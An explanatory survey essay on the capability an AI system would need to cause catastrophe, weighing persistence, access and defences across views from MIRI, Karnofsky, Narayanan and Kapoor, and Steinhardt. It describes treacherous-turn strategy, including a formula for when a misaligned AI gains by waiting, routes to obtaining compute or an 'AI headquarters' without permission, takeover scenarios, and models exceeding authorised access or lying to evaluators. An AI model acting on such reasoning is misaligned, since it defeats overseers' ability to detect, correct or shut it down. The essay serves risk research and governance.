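# The capability an AI system needs to cause a catastrophe, given persistence and access

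## What required capability, persistence and access mean

Required capability is the least ability an AI system needs to cause a given harm. It depends on the system's persistence (how long it keeps running and pursuing its aim), its access (the computers, money, permissions, data and people it can reach) and the defences it meets. Researchers do not agree on how high it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Some definitions assume a system more intelligent than humans and others assume a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

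An AI system that is no better than a competent professional can program decently and write a passable business letter. Could it cause a catastrophe if it never stopped working, remembered everything it had seen, and had permission to change a large bank's software? People with those skills almost never cause one, but they also sleep, forget, change jobs and sit beside colleagues who might notice what they are doing.

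The system in this example is an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools over many steps. The model picks a step, software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. Such an agent might do harm because of misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or it might do harm while following instructions perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misalignment as one route among several, alongside deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies to deploy systems too early. Someone who deliberately misuses a system supplies some of the skill and most of the planning, so the capability the system itself needs can differ a good deal between these routes.

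### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

California has one of the lowest bars. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53 for short, became law in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

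- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model's evading the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a drafting choice. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

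Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set a much higher bar in its 2023 safety policy, which *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) compares with the Californian definition. To meet the policy's threshold, an AI model must be the direct cause of a death toll in the thousands, or of losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, that would not have happened without it. Its causal test is also stricter. A model that made a billion-dollar fraud somewhat easier could "materially contribute" to it under the Californian wording, but it would not meet Anthropic's test, however large the fraud, if the fraudsters would have succeeded without the model.

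Academic definitions set the threshold higher still. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population, with recovery still possible. That is some 800 million people, 16 million times the Californian number. Two people who agree about what an AI system can do may therefore still disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

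Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three more severe outcomes, from which there is no recovery. Extinction means that no living humans remain. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it.

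Each of these harms requires a different capability, and the capability required does not simply rise with severity. One agent with authority to move a large bank's money might be enough to reach the Californian threshold. Extinction requires much more, because human populations are dispersed and differ in how far they depend on infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process that wrecked global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, through a long series of individually reasonable decisions to hand work over to machines. That route seems to require less skill at attack from any single system, but more usefulness.

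### Three senses of persistence

"Persistence" covers three properties that a system can have separately. It can keep running, or restart after an interruption. It can keep trying, returning to the same aim after a failure or a refusal. And it can retain information, so that what it learns on Monday is available on Tuesday. A thermostat has the first property and arguably the second, but not the third. An agent that loses its notes every night may try a thousand times and be no better informed on the last attempt than on the first.

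Information can carry forward in more than one way. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from what the model picks up from the text in front of it during a task. What it picks up from that text does not enter the weights, so it survives only if the surrounding software stores it, for instance in a file that the agent reads at the start of its next session.

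An AI system can persist without a will to survive. Scheduled jobs, memory features and long workflows are ordinary design choices, and an organisation that depends on a process may keep it going even when no single copy of the model runs continuously.

Computer security has an older use of "persistent", in "advanced persistent threat", a term for intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. NIST, the United States standards agency, describes an adversary that "pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period of time", adapts to the defenders' resistance and keeps up the contact it needs. This roughly covers all three senses of persistence. But the same definition begins with the adversary's sophisticated expertise and significant resources, so this human precedent is not by itself evidence that persistence can substitute for skill.

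Stix and colleagues use "persistence" in yet another sense, to mean how hard it is to interrupt a harm once it is under way. This is a property of the harm, so a system that ran for only a minute could cause a persistent harm.

### Access that a system holds and access it must obtain

A model with no channel to the outside world cannot affect it, however capable the model is. Even a system that only produces text has some influence if people act on what it writes. Stix and colleagues split access into affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions, the authorisations that govern their use. For example, an agent connected to a company's database may be authorised only to read it, so it cannot directly alter a record.

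The aspect of access that most affects required capability is how the system got it. An organisation may give the system inside access, such as permission to change a company's code, and this requires no ability from the system. Otherwise the system has to buy access, persuade someone to grant it, or steal it. Buying takes money, which the system must first earn or take. Persuasion takes social skill, though perhaps not much if the other person is badly informed, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate such users into widening the systems' permissions. Theft takes skill at breaking into computers, or a careless administrator. A scenario that begins "suppose the system controls a data centre" therefore leaves out the capability needed to gain that control, unless someone would plausibly hand the data centre over.

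The ways of getting access also differ in how easily people can undo them. An organisation knows, at least in principle, what access it has granted and can withdraw it, but it may not know what access a system has taken.

Models sometimes exceed the access they were given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test the company built in light of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it strays outside its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases.

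### Why required capability is conditional

A mediocre burglar with only one evening can't pick a good lock, but with a key the burglar doesn't need to. A burglar with a key and a year can also learn when the family goes on holiday and wait for a night when somebody forgets the alarm. The burglar needs more skill if a neighbour watches the street or the householder changes the lock every month. And even a year may not help with a safe in the bedroom if the burglar has no idea how safes work.

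Let R(H; P, A, D) be the least capability a system needs to cause harm H, given persistence P, access A and defences D. R falls or stays the same as P and A grow, because a system can stop early or leave extra permissions unused, and it rises or stays the same as D grows. In practice the variables interact, because a system that uses extra months also gives defenders more time to notice it.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a related expression, which treats an autonomous system's potential to produce serious effects as a function of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence (skill at acting where others respond and resist). They don't specify the function or put a scale on its terms, which is sensible because nobody has measured them. They also caution that duration is not a measure of danger, since a long-running process may stay tightly constrained and one brief action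 can have lasting consequences. A narrow ability can also matter greatly if it works through a powerful interface.

Ability also has more than one dimension. A plan may need excellent programming and hardly any social skill, or the reverse. R is therefore a list of minimum abilities, and there may be several such lists for the same harm. Most people would agree that persistence and access lower R, but they disagree about how far it falls before it hits a floor, the equivalent of the safe in the bedroom.

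### Time horizon and what AI systems can do in December 2026

The time horizon is the most widely used measure of AI agents' ability. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In a post of the same name (2025), METR explains that task length seemed the right thing to measure because agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

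The method starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

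METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, so it does not measure persistence in any of the three senses above. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The human used for comparison is a newcomer to the project, not an experienced employee. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

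As of December 2026, the leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported these figures from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI also speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there advance at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain, according to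 Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

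How long a task these models can handle reliably in ordinary work is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the extrapolations rest on a general index of ability, not on direct measurement by METR, but its direction fits METR's own observation that agents do worse on messier tasks. An attempt at catastrophe would involve some tasks with checkable answers, on which horizons are long, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. It would also involve messier tasks, such as deciding whom to approach,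 how long to stay hidden and what to do once investigators start asking questions.

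## The view that modest ability is not enough

Many people who study AI risk think, for two very different reasons, that only a very capable system could cause the worst harms, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, argue that such a system could overpower humanity, and that a weaker system with the same aims would do better to wait. Their critics reply that overpowering anyone takes resources, institutions and physical means, which intelligence alone does not supply. Both arguments are mainly about extinction and takeover, and are weaker for harms near California's threshold of $1 billion in damage.

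### Decisive advantage through superhuman ability

The best-known version of the superintelligence argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, restates the argument as a series of propositions. A machine that is easy to improve undergoes an "intelligence explosion", in which its intelligence rises faster and faster. The explosion gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defines as a technological lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". The machine's goals, which nobody can predict, then determine humanity's fate. The argument depends on the machine's intelligence relative to that of other systems, so it has no fixed level of ability at which danger begins.

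The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, explains how the advantage might arise. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The leading models of December 2026 fall well short of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also helped write MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025). The essay asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so get through nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a system to win a conflict with humanity for the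 same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

MIRI concedes that two hundred years of thinking would not produce two hundred years' worth of working technology, because experiments take time. If an experiment needs cells to grow for a month, the wait would feel like more than 800 years to scientists thinking at that speed. MIRI answers that they would plan and simulate at length so that they need few tests, as designers of space probes do. They would also favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which are quicker to build and test. Much of the argument depends on how far simulation can replace experiment, which is an empirical question.

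On this view, a superintelligence needs little access at the start because it can get the rest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several "checkpoints" at which people might still intervene: the system depends on humans for resources, the economy is not yet fully automated, somebody has to grant access to weapons of mass destruction, and people can switch the system off. The paper finds these unpromising once a superintelligence exists, because such a system could manipulate economic and technological systems to get resources, get weapons by hacking, and prepare for a shutdown. MIRI adds that developers will give it much of the access themselves. A superintelligence buried deep underground with no network connection would be harmless but useless, and people build AI because they want it to affect the world.

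On this view, persistence also comes with ability. MIRI holds that finishing long tasks in a surprising world takes both skill at getting around obstacles and a tendency to keep going, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. A sufficiently able system would therefore be persistent, and it would find or receive access.

Sources disagree about whether even superintelligence would be enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that other AI systems only slightly less intelligent might be able to resist the leader, and that a small lead is usually not decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, notes that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would require undermining its ability to threaten retaliation. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on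 the future of AI* (2025) collects claims that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower the others much as Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. That comparison is weak support for an argument about intelligence, because the conquistadors were no cleverer than the Aztecs but had steel, horses, local allies and, unintentionally, smallpox.

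Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that superintelligence is sufficient to cause extinction, not that it is necessary. MIRI's nation of scientists is a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, not for what a dangerous system must be able to do. MIRI comes closest to claiming that superintelligence is necessary when it calls lower levels of capability "passively safe" and says that an AI's resistance to interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than humans. Its examples of "limited AI mishaps" are a wave of bot-driven misinformation during a health emergency and a widespread slowdown of the internet. But it does not argue that humanity would survive every system that is more than a nuisance but less than a superintelligence.

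Others treat the question as open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the level of intelligence needed for a decisive advantage among its unanswered research questions. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the objection to AI risk that "superintelligence is required", arguing that specialised ability, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can make a less capable system consequential. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential outcome.

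### Why a weaker system might wait

An argument about strategy gives something closer to a minimum level of capability. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a pattern that *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains as AI systems behaving well while weak and dangerously when strong. People who discover that a system's aims conflict with theirs will probably shut it down or retrain it, and either would defeat the system's aims. A system that can work this out has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this to *King Lear*, in which a daughter shows devotion only as long as it serves her. MIRI considers the strategy so obvious that even relatively unintelligent humans can usually manage it.

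Persistence and access matter a great deal here, because the system has to keep the same aim throughout the wait, and people give it more access as it behaves well. If a model runs a company's payroll without error for two years, the company may well let it manage the treasury next.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that waiting makes sense only if the system expects the threat of modification to end at some point. A system might also behave deceptively if it mistakenly believes it has an opportunity to defect.

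A simple comparison makes the dependence clearer. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds now, q the chance that a later attempt succeeds, and s the chance that the system survives until then with its aim intact. If a failed attempt rules out another, waiting is the better choice when

s × q > p

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of succeeding if it tries now and a 90% chance if it tries later, but only a 50% chance that the developer won't retrain or replace it first. Waiting then gives it a 45% chance of success. But if the chance of avoiding retraining or replacement is also only 2%, waiting gives it a 1.8% chance, and it does slightly better by trying at once. A weak system may therefore have a reason to act early even if it judges its own weakness correctly.

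It may also misjudge how weak it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If s × q is still 45% in the comparison, an agent with a 22% chance of immediate success ought to wait, but it will act if it believes that chance is 77%. The agents in the study were not planning to seize power, and nobody knows whether they would make the same error if they were.

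*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model knows when not to act. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Every model was overconfident, and stayed so after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, but it got hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do.

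That kind of caution might be enough for the waiting argument, since a system that turns down most risky opportunities is waiting whether or not it understands its limits. A longer test was less reassuring. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 500 software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent like that, halfway through a failing plan, might not notice that it should stop.

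Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites evidence that models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, but does not settle whether this ability grows with capability.

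Overconfidence makes a patient, well-timed takeover less likely but premature attempts more likely, and a premature attempt at something large could still do serious damage before somebody stops it. MIRI describes an early case of poor timing in a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, where a model with secret instructions from its training reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI worries that people see such clumsy behaviour and conclude that all behaviour of this kind is harmless.

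The waiting argument applies only to strategic systems with large ambitions. It is no reason to expect restraint from a system that is not strategic, or from one that could achieve its aim with a large theft.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the whole discussion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they say that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology.

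Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to catastrophe. Greater capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they try to ensure that an extremely powerful system would have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, but they want to block the first step by keeping power away from AI systems. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design.

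MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will eventually make better moves than people. MIRI adds that real life is harder to defend than a chess position because attackers have many more options. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is a special case in which raw speed decides the outcome, and that few real tasks are like it. They predict that AI will not do much better than teams of trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by existing persuasion tests, some of which ask for nothing more costly than giving a £20 bonus to charity.

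AI's more recent successes in mathematics suggest that it can pass the best humans on more tasks than their essay might lead a reader to expect. But mathematics, like chess, has answers that a machine can check, so success there is weak evidence about whether a system could persuade a bank manager to hand over the keys.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay from the days of GPT-3, has better examples of what intelligence can't do alone. It argues that a brilliant AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. No system could reliably start a civil war in Brazil through a chain of odd, apparently unrelated actions, because the world is too noisy to predict that well. Hitler was a gifted orator, but he was speaking to a country that already felt humiliated, and no amount of eloquence would have persuaded Germans that paperclips were the only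 thing worth making.

Still, the essay does not set a very high bar. Nintil rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, but judges that a system could threaten humanity's existence without them, given enough time. The system would be something like the staff of Google, if they could share thoughts directly, remember everything and think a hundred times faster than normal. That is far beyond an ordinary professional, but it is a hundred times slower than MIRI's nation of scientists and needs no radical new science. In Nintil's scenario, more time makes up for some of the genius that MIRI's scenario requires.

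Sienicki and Sienicki make the separation between intelligence and power more explicit. They write

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for usable resources, d for the authority that people have delegated, k for coordination with other systems and institutions, and η for the surrounding environment and its controls. They do not say what F is, and they do not require every factor to be large. The useful part is the distinction between r and d. A model that drafts a payment for a manager to sign and a model that sends the payment itself may be identical, with the same database and the same software. They differ only in d, and the first leaves somebody a chance to say no.

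### Defenders and recovery

If an AI system keeps running for a year, its opponents have that year to study failed attacks, repair the flaws that made them possible and run their own AI systems around the clock. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which automatically test software for faults, and that defenders can often inspect their own systems more closely than an attacker can. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. If they are right, a rogue system's ability should be measured against that of an organisation with comparable AI systems, and high absolute ability may bring no advantage.

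Societies may recover when prevention fails. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describing resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is the early internet. Worms spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws eventually made such attacks harder.

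This history is better evidence for recovery than for the view that an attacker needs great ability. The teenagers had modest skills, and they succeeded because the defences did not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the next transition to be smooth by default. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology, and that the US government's investment in resilience has been underwhelming.

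For the most severe harms, Sienicki and Sienicki give recovery a place in the arithmetic. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q the probability that, if it happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of an existential outcome that includes such a catastrophe is then

p × (1 − Q)

With a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 98% chance of avoiding all three endpoints, the result is 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. But the formula shows why a system that could cause a catastrophe might still be far from able to end civilisation, because it would also have to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

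The possibility of recovery greatly raises the capability needed to cause extinction, but it hardly changes what is needed to meet a legal threshold that counts deaths, because recovery does not undo them. The argument from recovery also does not cover a gradual loss of control, which Sienicki and Sienicki count in a separate term because there may be no disaster to recover from. To reverse that loss, people would have to notice it while institutions still worked well enough to let them.

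Persistence also weakens the recovery argument because a system that was still running and pursuing its aim could study the plans for repairs and attack the work. Engineers rebuilding a bridge after an earthquake don't face that threat. Recovery may also depend on the same power, communications and institutions that failed, so Q could be lowest when p is high.

### Whether organisations will withhold access

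Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI more access, including to important work, as it builds a record of reliability. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, audits, reversible actions and "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

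This kind of gradual promotion should catch a clumsy system, but it works much less well against a patient one, which would earn promotion by behaving well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to help detect deception, and relying on further layers of defence if detection fails. Their case therefore depends on those defences working, as well as on the probation period.

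This view also depends on organisations choosing to control their AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation can deal with firms that cut corners. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, has also done best commercially. But they admit that social media went differently, since its harms were hard to trace to a product and market pressure did not correct them. They also expect a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, which makes its work harder for people to follow and control. They leave military AI out of their analysis. In their newsletter they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and recommending that organisations limit AI's access does not show that they will.

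Access can also become hard to take back. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that operators may widen a system's role over time, so its restrictions at launch are poor evidence of later ones. A reviewer may approve decisions without the time or knowledge to assess them. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to operate without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, whose misbehaviour might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents. The agent in this example needs a very large amount of access but no particular brilliance. If power comes mainly from resources and authority, a mediocre system that a bank trusts to handle its payments already holds a good part of the bank's power, while a brilliant system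 without resources or authority may be harmless.

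## The view that human-level ability is enough in large numbers

If power comes mainly from resources, a huge number of workers with ordinary ability might have enough power to cause a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky's post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, summarises Bostrom's case about superintelligence and then sets it aside. Karnofsky instead asks readers to imagine a vast, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, and Karnofsky thinks they should be just as alarmed by AI systems in that position.

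### Karnofsky's argument

The argument starts with an AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, the developer's computers can run a very large number of copies. Some copies earn money through paid work or financial trading and use it to rent computers for more copies. Others research how to run the model on less computing power. Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions. If they then cooperated against people, humanity would face an opponent with similar skills and comparable numbers.

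Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and he considers only whether such systems would win.

Karnofsky expects the copies to guard against people switching off their servers by behaving well while their numbers grow and meanwhile acquiring an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run computers safely. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the copies might make it look as if they were doing useful work on a company's own servers. Both routes depend on getting computing power without permission, which may be much harder than the post suggests.

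### The calculation and what it depends on

Karnofsky took the numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

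The computing power used to train a human-level AI system could run some 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

If a copy needs ten times as much computing power, 10^15 FLOP per second, the same calculation gives 32 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. If a copy needs only 10^13, it gives 3.2 billion. The number of copies is a ratio, so a tenfold error in either input changes the result tenfold. If both inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that reduces the number of copies, there would be 3 million, not much more than the workforce of the world's largest employer.

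One reason to expect errors in that direction is that developers, who in 2022 improved their models mainly by spending more on training, have since found that models also do better when they use more computing power on each task. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a developer reaches human level by using 100 times as much per task, the same computers can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they replace, in which case the copies could not earn enough to pay for more copies.

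Prices so far support Karnofsky's view. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), debugging that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But this comparison applies only to tasks that the model can already do, and a complete remote worker also has to do the tasks that it can't.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a plausible range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how to convert a model's output into human work. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Dividing that by the number of tokens a person thinks in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. A third method, which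 compares the company's hardware with the human brain, gives about 100,000.

Later forecasts give similar or larger numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Fortune (2026) quotes him as giving it "a fairly good shot at taking over the world".

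Companies also have other uses for their computers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that about 60% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving customers, 30% to training the next model and 10% to experiments. A developer that used all its computing power to run new copies would have to stop all three. Many copies would therefore be doing work for customers, though they might still be useful to a conspiracy.

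### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

In 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more detailed forecast. His *What will GPT-2030 look like?* extrapolates existing trends to a hypothetical model in 2030. The computing power used to train it would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. That is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. Steinhardt thinks such gaps arise mainly because his forecast allows for a coming shortage of training text.

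Steinhardt's copies have identical weights, so a developer can combine what each one learns into a single update and give it to all of them, which isn't possible with human workers. If a million copies each learned from a day's work, the model would gain more than 2,500 years of experience. It would probably gain less knowledge than that suggests, since much of the experience would be repetitive.

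In a second post, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), Steinhardt added human-level planning to the imaginary model and described four ways it could lead to catastrophe. He did not expect a system with all the assumed abilities until about 2035, though some of those abilities have arrived early.

| Ability assumed in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman programming and hacking | Largely here for tasks with checkable results |
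| Superhuman persuasion | In dispute |
| Superhuman design of proteins on paper | Partly here, in specialised systems |
| Copying itself, given enough computers | Here, in the sense that one model can run as very many copies |
| Sharing what each copy learns with the rest | Possible through retraining, but learning on the job remains a weakness |
| Thinking five times as fast as people | Here in words per minute, less clearly in work done |
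| Human-level planning, decisions and understanding of the world | Not yet reliable in work that calls for judgment |

The speed advantage of AI models is easy to overstate, because a model may use many more tokens than a person on the same task. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 30,000 tokens an hour, but GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. A model that produced words five times as fast as a person could therefore take anywhere from about 40 minutes to nearly seven hours to finish such a task.

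In Steinhardt's first scenario, a user tells the model to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Collecting information becomes its overriding aim. It breaks into computers to run thousands more copies of itself, predicts that people will try to stop it, and attacks power grids and communications before they can. In one week, 2,600 copies do 50 years of work. Steinhardt didn't have the model take over its own data centre, where it could have run millions of copies, because he judged that the safeguards there would probably catch it.

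In the second scenario, companies compete by letting AI systems make increasingly ruthless business decisions, until one system sells hundreds of millions of household robots that it secretly controls. In the third, a government's cyberattack spreads beyond its intended targets when some copies lose the restrictions on what they can attack, and people permanently lose the use of their computers. In the fourth, terrorists steal a biological model, recruit a few trained biologists and spend two years engineering a virus. Two biology experts told Steinhardt that the fourth scenario was probably infeasible as described, partly because the group could not repeatedly test its designs on people. They thought other routes to a very deadly virus were more feasible.

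For each scenario, Steinhardt gave a probability between 3% and 20% that "something like it" was possible if such a system existed. A catastrophe would also require a system to make the attempt and succeed, so these are not probabilities of catastrophe. He found the second and third scenarios most plausible. The figures are one researcher's judgment in 2023. His estimate of the overall risk fell moderately after he looked into the details of hacking and biology.

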